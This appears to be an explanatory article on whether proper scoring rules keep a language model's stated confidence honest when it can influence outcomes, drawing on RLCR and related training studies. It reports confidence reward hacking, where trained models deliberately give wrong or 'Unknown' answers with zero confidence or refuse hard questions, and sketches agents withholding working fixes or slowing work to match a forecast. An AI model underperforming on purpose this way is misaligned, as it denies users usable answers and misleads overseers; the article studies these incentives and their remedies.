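# Do proper scoring rules make a language model's confidence honest when it can influence the outcome?

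## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and the assumption behind it

A scoring rule is a formula that awards points to a stated probability based on the outcome. Meteorologists first used scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, and developers now use them to train language models to state how likely an answer is to be right or a task is to succeed. Developers favour strictly proper rules, under which a forecaster gets its highest expected score only by stating the true probability of the event. This guarantee holds only if the forecaster has no influence on the event. A language model often does have influence, because it wrote the answer being judged or because people act on what it tells them.

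Stated confidence is a number that a model writes with its answer, such as "Canberra, 97%". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives a short history of the idea. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin and colleagues taught models to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a chat model for its confidence can work better than using the probabilities it assigns to its own words.

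People cannot check every answer, so they need a model's stated confidence to be honest if they are to use it to decide which answers to check. Ordinary training discourages this honesty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that reasoning models usually get one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Since a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores the same as a mistake, there is no penalty for guessing with full confidence. They cite studies in which models that were well calibrated at the start became overconfident after this kind of training. To fix this, they add a scoring rule to the reward.

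### Why the honest number scores best

Write c for the stated confidence, y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and p for the true probability of the event, given everything the model says and does. The Brier score is

−(c − y)²

so the best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. Suppose that p is fixed. With probability p the event happens and the score is −(1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is −c². The expected score is therefore

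−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −c² + 2pc − p = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The stated confidence c appears only in the first square on the right. That square is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so c = p is the unique best report.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: log c if the event occurs, log(1 − c) if it does not. Its expected value, p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c), is highest only when c equals p, so the log score is strictly proper too. It has no lower limit, and a forecaster who states certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity. Language models are trained with this rule early on, since the standard loss for predicting text is the log score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

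Not every reasonable-looking formula has the property. The linear score pays the forecaster exactly the probability it gave to what happened. Here are the expected scores under all three rules when the true probability is 0.7:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
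| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Under the linear score, a forecaster who is 70% sure does best by reporting 100%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give a similar counterexample for forecasts of continuous quantities and note that the linear score is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal.

The same algebra shows that a forecaster who believes the probability is b expects the most points from stating b, whether or not b is right. This matters for language models because a written answer is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the objective probability of correctness is then 0 or 1, and add that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be unsure which. So a proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to report its belief, but does not make that belief accurate.

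### Paying for accuracy and paying for predictability

The expected Brier score has two parts. The first, −(c − p)², penalizes inaccuracy. The second, −p(1 − p), is the predictability term, which depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. It equals −0.25 for a coin toss, −0.09 for an event with probability 0.9, and zero for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster who cannot influence p can ignore this term, since it adds the same amount to the score of every report.

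A forecaster that can change p, the probability of the event, can score better with an inaccurate forecast of a predictable event than with an honest forecast of an unpredictable one. An honest forecast of a coin toss scores −0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the forecaster can raise p to 0.95 but has to state 0.75. It loses 0.04 because its forecast is off by 0.20 and another 0.0475 because the outcome is still uncertain, so its average score is −0.0875.

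Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing weather forecast scores from different places or seasons confuses the forecaster's skill with how predictable the weather was. The usual correction is a skill score, which compares the forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, typically the long-run climate record. Skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying rule is proper and the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. However, Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

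Choosing another strictly proper rule does not remove the predictability term. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on half of days and 90% on the other half. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of day apart states 70% every day and scores G(0.7) on average. A forecaster who can tell them apart would get the same average by stating 70% every day, but under a strictly proper rule it scores higher on average by stating the true chance each day. The average of G(0.5) and G(0.9) is therefore higher than G(0.7). Under the Brier score, that average is −0.17 and G(0.7) is −0.21.

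The same reasoning works for any two probabilities mixed in any proportion, and that is the definition of a strictly convex function, one whose graph sags below every straight line drawn between two of its points. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the argument in two lines of algebra, with the signs reversed because they treat scores as penalties. Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse as well. Leaving aside some technical exceptions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score from stating c, while the true probability is p, has the form

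G(c) + G′(c)(p − c)

for some strictly convex G, where G′ is its slope. Seen as a function of p, this is the straight line that touches the graph of G at c. A forecaster who misreports earns the height of the line instead of the height of the curve, and the gap between them is the price of the misreport. For the Brier score G(p) is −p(1 − p) and the gap is (c − p)², which gives back the two terms found above. For the log score G(p) is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory.

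The strict convexity of G makes honesty the best report for a fixed event, but it also gives a forecaster who can influence the event a reason to do so. Between 0 and 1, a strictly convex function is highest at one of the ends, so an honest forecaster's expected score is highest when the outcome is certain. From any probability p in between, a shift in at least one direction raises that score. Adding points that depend only on the outcome keeps the rule proper but can't remove this incentive, because it adds a straight line to G, which can tilt the curve but not flatten it.

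### An assumption from weather forecasting

The founders of the theory had little reason to worry that forecasters might influence the outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written for the United States Weather Bureau, was concerned with "hedging", in which forecasters worked out which forecast would score well because that was easier than working out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and he did not discuss forecasters influencing the weather.

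Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would give his actual subjective probabilities. In 1971, Savage made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended the characterisation of proper scoring rules from finite lists of outcomes to outcomes of every kind.

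McCarthy stated the assumption in his 1956 paper that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. The assumption fails if either party influences the event, including when the principal does so by acting on the forecast. According to Boeken and colleagues, most later work makes the same assumption without stating it.

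The 1981 letter shows that McCarthy had also thought about people who control the outcome they are paid for. His weatherman could run experiments at his own expense, and McCarthy asked how to pay him so that he would run the ones his client would want. The experiments could change what the weatherman knew about the weather, but not the weather itself. A contractor whose work fully determines how a business does was a different and harder case. McCarthy conjectured, without offering a theorem, that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business.

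When a forecast influences the outcome, "honest" needs a more careful definition, because making the forecast may change what the forecaster believes. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it equals what the forecaster believes given that it makes that report. When the forecast can't affect the event, this is the ordinary meaning of honesty.

### Calibration, honesty and discrimination

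Researchers can rarely look up what a model believes, so they test its stated confidence against results. The most common test is for calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps to get the expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score.

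A model can have zero calibration error while its confidence gives users almost no information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. If it gets 60% of questions right and always states 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the number to pick out the wrong answers. This model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that always states 60% scores 0.5, the same as random numbers would.

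Brier made this point in 1950. In his example it rained on three of ten occasions, and he observed that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best to state 30% every time. On the scale used here, that scores −0.21 per forecast. The actual forecasts in his table, most of them closer to 0 or 1, scored about −0.095. He wrote that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1.

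Current language models show the same gap. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 and an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. The researchers then relabelled the confidence levels, keeping their order, so that each matched its observed accuracy. The calibration error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032, but the AUROC did not change because the answers were still ranked in the same order. Poor calibration of this kind is easier to correct afterwards than poor discrimination.

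*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern by splitting the Brier score into components. Stated confidence and a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had nearly the same calibration error (0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically), but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution, which measures how much success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall rate. The comparison of calibration errors is rough because the pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal.

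Proper scoring rules reward discrimination as well as calibration, through the predictability term. The earlier model, which is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, has an average Brier score of −0.24. Another model, equally accurate, might state 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and be right that often in each half. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores −0.15 and has an AUROC of about 0.81. Its advantage comes entirely from facing less uncertainty on each question because it knows more, like McCarthy's weatherman with his experiments. The predictability term therefore serves a purpose, which is to reward forecasters for finding out more. But it gives the same reward to a forecaster who makes the event itself more certain.

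Honesty is separate from both measures. A model that sincerely holds 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated but dishonest, if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones but states 60% for all of them. When this second model can't influence the event, a strictly proper rule rewards it for reporting its actual confidence in each answer, with a score of −0.15 instead of −0.24 in the example above.

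### Three ways for a model to reach the event

A language model can break McCarthy's assumption by choosing the answer or action that it then assigns a probability to. Damani and colleagues train a model to write an answer and then its confidence in that answer, so p depends on which answer the model picked. The proof still holds for any one answer, because stating a confidence afterwards does not change the answer, but it no longer covers the choice of answer. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets the best possible score. Damani and colleagues raise this danger and award points for correctness to remove it. An agent that forecasts whether it will finish a task has even more influence over the outcome, because it keeps acting after it states its confidence.

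People may also react to the forecast. Drivers who hear that a road will be busy take another one, and investors who read a gloomy outlook sell. Here p depends on c, so changing the stated number changes both parts of the expected score. Each possible report would lead to its own probability, so there is no longer a single true probability to report. A forecast that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a performative prediction.

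In other cases, the model gives a conditional forecast, with one probability for each possible action, and a person or program uses it to pick the action that looks best. The assumption fails here even if the forecast doesn't change how likely the outcome is under each action, because the forecast still determines which probability can be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with two roads, one with traffic that is hard to predict and one with traffic that is easy to predict. A forecaster can send every driver to the easy road by falsely warning of a terrible jam on the hard one, then get a good score for accurately forecasting traffic on the easy road. The false warning doesn't lower its score, because nobody finds out what the traffic on the hard road would have been.

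## A model scored on an answer it chose itself

A model that states how likely its own answer is to be right can't change which answer is correct, but it controls p through its choice of answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, it can lower p by submitting "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

Developers train models for this task with reinforcement learning. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. A checker, usually a short program, compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. A formula then turns the mark and the confidence into a reward. The training program repeats this several times for each question (32 times in Damani and colleagues' experiments), then adjusts the model to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

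The adjustment normally applies to the whole output, including the answer. If a wrong answer with low confidence scores higher than a serious attempt, training makes wrong answers more common. This can happen without the model planning it, as long as it sometimes produces such an answer by chance.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Suppose the best answer the model can find has a 40% chance of being right, so p = 0.4. Under the Brier score alone, its best average score with that answer is −p(1 − p) = −0.24, which it gets by stating 40%. If it writes an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0%, it scores 0. It could also score 0 with an answer that was certain to be right, but it often has no such answer, and it can always write a wrong one.

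*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model answers wrongly or gives up on purpose so that it can score well by stating very low confidence.

The obvious remedy is a correctness reward, which means extra points for a right answer. With one extra point, the honest attempt earns

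p − p(1 − p) = p² = 0.16

and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, so effort wins. But the remedy depends on the size of the reward. If the Brier score counts double, the honest attempt earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p = −0.08

and spoiling the answer wins again. Here is what an honest attempt earns on average under four rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all of them.

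| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Tan and colleagues call the last three rewards Brier-1, Brier-2 and Log-1, where the number is the weight on the scoring rule. Under Brier-2, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Under Log-1, the threshold is about 64.8%.

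### How large the correctness reward has to be

Let R be the correctness reward, k the weight on the scoring rule, and G(p) the expected score of an honest forecaster, as before. An honest attempt has an expected total of Rp + kG(p). For a better answer always to score at least as high as a worse one, the slope of this total in p, R + kG′(p), must never be negative. G is convex, so its slope is lowest at p = 0, and the condition only needs checking there. For the Brier score, G′(p) = 2p − 1, which is −1 at p = 0, so the condition is R ≥ k.

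G′(c) is also the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one when the stated confidence is c. At a confidence near 0, a wrong answer scores better because the low confidence was accurate. The correctness reward has to make up at least that difference.

With the log score, no correctness reward is large enough. At confidence c, a wrong answer scores log((1 − c)/c) more than a correct one. This difference is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a sufficient correctness reward exists only if the difference has an upper limit.

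When the condition is broken, giving up can beat honest effort over a wider range of p than the slope suggests. Under Brier-2, the honest total 2p² − p falls until p = 0.25 and then rises, but it stays below zero until p = 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly would score slightly higher by getting slightly better at it, but higher still by giving up, which brings p and the total to zero.

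Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer may itself depend on the stated confidence. Let f(c) be the total reward for a right answer and g(c) the total for a wrong one. They prove that the reward gives no incentive to misreport or to spoil an answer exactly when three things hold:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1;
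- this shared ratio is never positive;
- as the confidence approaches 0, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The equation means that a small move away from the true probability gains nothing, and the sign makes the true probability a maximum instead of a minimum. Together they make the scoring proper. The last condition ensures that the scoring doesn't reward less effort. If the ratio is negative everywhere, honesty and best effort are strictly better than the alternatives. A rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence, meets only the weak version of these conditions, since it gives the model no reason either to lie about its confidence or to report it honestly.

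One of the rewards they test gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Like the log score, it has an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes, but it passes because it gives 0 for either answer at zero confidence. So the log score is unsafe here because of its unlimited penalty for right answers given with low confidence, and its harsh penalty for confident mistakes does not reduce effort.

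### Training with a correctness reward and a Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It uses R = k = 1, the smallest correctness reward that meets the condition for the Brier score. They prove that, for any given answer, expected reward is still highest when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with accurate confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under this reward but does not show that training will produce it.

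For their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two passages of text. Each question came with eight passages. These included both relevant passages for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so low confidence was often warranted. The researchers compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness.

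| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, where both methods reached about 73% accuracy, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar material, where the error was still large, at 0.21. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. Results also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

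RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, and this analysis could have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the reward separately, and most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to write the analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without writing one.

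Strictly, these confidences are estimates of the probability that the checker will mark the answer correct. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a well-calibrated confidence has to account for the chance that a correct answer is marked wrong because it is worded differently.

Their other experiments show what happens when the condition fails. They continued training the accuracy-trained model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they used the same reward to train only the analysis and the confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. This comes close to restoring McCarthy's assumption, since the reward no longer acts directly on the choice of answer. However, the AUROC was only 0.53, so the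 confidences hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

A separate model that grades finished answers fully satisfies the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. Damani and colleagues trained one the same size as the model it graded. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.66, both close to RLCR's. On mathematics, it separated right from wrong answers better than plain RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The drawback is that developers have to train and run two large models.

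A small guessing game tested the log score. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to answer −1, an invalid option, with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model learned to answer −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score in place of the log score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR. The model had an incentive to give up in both cases, but it did so only in the game, where the instructions offered that option.

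### Where hacking appeared and where it did not

Damani and colleagues had found hacking under a combined reward only in an artificial game, but in July 2026 Tan and colleagues found it on ordinary datasets. They trained three small open models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The datasets were two collections of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with relevant passages removed at random.

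Under the Brier or log score alone, the collapse was nearly total. Qwen 2.5 got at most 0.03% of questions right on any dataset at any level of difficulty, Gemma got none, and Qwen 3 got 1% or less overall. The combined rewards gave much less uniform results. These are the overall accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and dataset | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 67.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 |
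| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath-103K | 42.4 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA with passages removed | 42.0 | 41.7 | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3, HotpotQA with passages removed | 43.7 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath-103K | 45.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 4, HotpotQA with passages removed | 39.8 | 41.9 | 29.8 | 42.0 |

The clearest evidence that the models were responding to the incentive comes from Qwen 2.5 on the altered HotpotQA, where questions were harder when more of the relevant passages were missing. Brier-2 should make the model give up on questions it would probably get wrong and still try to answer the rest. Compared with training for correctness only, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when both relevant passages were present, from 43% to 23% when one was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. These are relative losses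 of about 16%, 45% and 54%. Log-1, which has a higher threshold, lowered accuracy more at every level, leaving only 2% on the hardest questions.

Qwen 3 followed the same pattern. For this model, the researchers also had another language model judge whether each response was a refusal. On the hardest questions, Qwen 3 refused 6% of the time after training for correctness only, 53% under Brier-2 and 66% under Log-1.

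Several results fit the theory less well. Neither hackable reward did much harm on the unaltered HotpotQA, and Brier-2 did almost none on BigMath, even on the hardest third of problems, where the model's accuracy was only about 32%. Gemma kept its accuracy under Log-1 but lost a quarter of it under Brier-2, the opposite of what the thresholds predict. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 3 refused fewer than 1% of questions under either reward. Its accuracies there are hard to compare because many of its outputs broke the required format.

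Low starting accuracy may explain part of this, since the thresholds apply to a model's accuracy during training, before it has improved. Qwen 2.5 began at 16% on DeepMath-103K, where it collapsed completely, and at 44% on HotpotQA, where it did not. But it began at 25% on BigMath and lost little there. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work. For now, a developer can calculate whether hacking would increase a model's reward, but not whether a given model will discover it.

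Meeting the condition did not guarantee full effort either. The reward that combines c with c + log(1 − c) passes every test in the theorem, but Qwen 2.5 trained with it reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 42% when trained for correctness only. Even Brier-1 gives little incentive to attempt very hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average under a pure correctness reward and 0.0025 under Brier-1. After training with Brier-1, Qwen 3 refused 25% of the hardest HotpotQA questions, about the same as before training (27%). Training for correctness only had nearly eliminated refusals. Accuracy on those questions was 19% with Brier-1 and 21% with correctness only. A correctness reward somewhat above the minimum would strengthen the incentive to attempt them.

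Developers who prefer the log score can make it safe by limiting how low the stated confidence can go and giving the score a small enough weight. In these experiments the model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, and the training program converted a 0 into 1/202, or about 0.5%. At that confidence, a wrong answer's log score is higher than a right answer's by log 201, or about 5.3 points, so the log score is safe if its weight is no more than about 0.19 of the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues used almost exactly that weight and found no hacking on any model or dataset. The limit on confidence is not enough by itself, since Log-1 used the same range at full weight. The smaller weight also gives the model less incentive to be calibrated. On the altered HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 had a calibration error of 0.10 with this reward, compared with 0.06 with Brier-1.

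### Penalties tied to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues arrived at a similar kind of reward. Their 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is about the same incentive to guess, but in the tests that developers use to evaluate models. As Tan and colleagues describe the scheme, the test has a stated confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

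If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above the threshold t. With p = 0.4, the average is 0.2 points when the threshold is 25% and −1.4 when it is 75%, so the model should answer only in the first case.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Damani and colleagues tried a reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the 50% threshold on a different scale. Accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with RLCR, but when they later asked the model for confidences, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

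Using many thresholds at once solves this. The model can state a confidence c, after which the grader draws a threshold t at random. If t is below c, the answer counts, and if t is above c, the grader treats the model as having declined. Overstating c makes the answer count at some thresholds where the model expects to lose points, and understating c stops it from counting at some where the model expects to gain them. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the reward described earlier. If low thresholds are more likely, with density 2(1 − t), the averages are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the RLCR reward.

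This also explains why these rewards resist hacking. A deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 never counts in any test, so it earns nothing, while an honest attempt counts only in tests where its expected gain is positive, so its expected reward is at least as high. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted mixture of such tests, plus a fixed amount for a right answer that is at least as large as the fixed amount for a wrong one.

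### Is "Unknown, confidence 0" dishonest?

By the end of training with a hackable reward, Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The checker never marks "Unknown" as correct, so that confidence is accurate. The model's report is therefore honest in the sense used so far, which is all the scoring rule guarantees.

The model has withheld its best answer and the probability that this answer is right. Someone who could have used an answer with a 40% chance of being right gets nothing, and may conclude that the model had no candidate. The word "Unknown" creates this false impression, and a rule that scores only the number does not penalize the model for it.

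Giving up is sometimes appropriate. When both relevant passages are missing, "Unknown" may be the most useful reply, and in medicine or law a developer may prefer it to a guess that is probably wrong. Tan and colleagues show how to adjust a reward so that it deliberately favours giving up on questions the model is likely to get wrong. They leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or offer a guess with a confidence near 0. Brier-2 and Log-1 are a problem because their weights set the threshold for giving up as a side effect, and the developer may never have calculated that threshold.

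The shortfall in accuracy is also easy to miss. On the altered HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 trained with Log-1 had a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.06 and 0.75 with Brier-1. Anyone comparing the two models on their confidences alone would choose the Log-1 model, which got 9.5% of the questions right, over the Brier-1 model, which got 41.7%. Watching accuracy during training may not reveal the shortfall either. Under Brier-2, Qwen 3's accuracy on the same dataset rose from 31% to 37% while its refusals on the hardest questions doubled. The size of the shortfall was clear only in comparison with a model trained for correctness alone.

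Another way to get the withheld answer is to ask for more than one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list several different answers, each with its own confidence. For example, given a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is one point for each right answer minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, the Brier penalty on each has a weight of one third, well inside the limit, so even an unlikely answer is worth including.

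On a dataset of medical diagnoses, where several conditions can count as correct, sets of three answers contained 0.77 right answers on average, compared with 0.65 when Puri and colleagues sampled three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first choice was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%.

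## An agent that forecasts its own success

A coding agent might say it has a 30% chance of fixing a bug, then work on the bug for an hour. Because it states the number first, its work can influence whether the number turns out to be right. In the single-answer experiments, the model wrote its answer before it stated a confidence, so the number could not affect the answer.

### The incentive after the forecast

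Once the agent has stated c, only the outcome is open. Under the Brier score it gets −(1 − c)² if it succeeds and −c² if it fails, so success earns

c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1

more points than failure. This is negative whenever c is below 50%. Suppose the agent said 30% and then finds the bug. Submitting the fix scores −0.49 and leaving the bug in place scores −0.09, so the agent gains 0.4 points by withholding a fix that works. Above 50%, the score adds to the incentive to succeed.

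Now add one point for success and give the Brier score a weight of w. Success is then worth

1 + w(2c − 1)

more than failure. The difference is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1 − w, so failing never pays if w is at most 1, the same limit as for single answers. With a larger weight, failing pays whenever c is below (w − 1)/(2w), which is 25% for w = 2. With an equally weighted log score, success is worth 1 + log(c/(1 − c)) more than failure, which is negative below about 27%. Here is how much more success earns than failure after different forecasts:

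| Stated confidence | Brier score alone | Success + Brier | Success + 2 × Brier | Success + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.20 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.39 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.39 |

The thresholds were higher for single answers, at 50% for the double-weighted Brier score and 64.8% for the log score, because the model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An agent that has already forecast a 40% chance of success can no longer get a perfect score by failing. But if it plans its forecast and effort together, the higher thresholds apply, because it can forecast 0% and then fail on purpose.

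A forecast below the threshold can also give the agent a reason to make it false. Suppose an agent would succeed 20% of the time if it tried, and again let w = 2. If it says 20% and tries, it earns −0.12 on average. If it says 20% and fails on purpose, it earns −0.08. But failing on purpose makes its actual chance of success 0%, so the 20% report is not honest in the sense used here, even though it correctly describes the agent's ability. The agent can report honestly only by saying 0% and then failing. That report doesn't give the agent's chance of success if it tried, which is what someone deciding whether to start the job wants to know.

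### Sabotage and slow work

Researchers described this problem in people long before anyone scored language models. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company whose internal prediction market on a product's release gives staff a reason to sabotage the release. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes forecasters who report first and can then act to change the probabilities, just as the agent can.

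Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to do things the principal does not want, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. For a task that either succeeds or fails, where the principal wants success, the requirement is the one derived above: success must earn at least as high a score as failure, whatever the forecast. They also found that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost on the order of n times as much as one without the property. This expense matters less in training, where reward points cost the developer nothing, but a larger reward for success makes the confidence score a smaller share of the total.

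Forecasting how long a task will take creates the same incentive. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a software worker and a manager who predict a completion time, after which the worker chooses how hard to work. The worker cannot report the task finished before it is, but can delay reporting it. If the score is the negative squared error in days and the forecast was ten days, a worker who finishes after six gets −16 for reporting it then and 0 for waiting until day ten.

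Their remedy adds a payment that depends only on the actual completion time and falls fast enough over time that finishing sooner always earns more. With squared error and a limit of 20 days, a charge of 40 points per day is enough. A worker who forecast day ten then earns −16 − 240 = −256 by reporting on day six and −400 by waiting until day ten. The charge leaves the best forecast unchanged, and a reward for success serves the same purpose for an agent. Bacon and colleagues also require that the worker and manager cannot gain by colluding, since they might otherwise agree on slow work, whose completion time is easier to predict.

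### Scoring every step

Many agents state a new confidence at each step, so that a person or program can stop them when it drops. This makes it easy to get the weights wrong. If an attempt has T steps, and the developer adds up all the Brier scores but pays for success only once, success is worth

1 + w[(2c₁ − 1) + (2c₂ − 1) + … + (2c_T − 1)]

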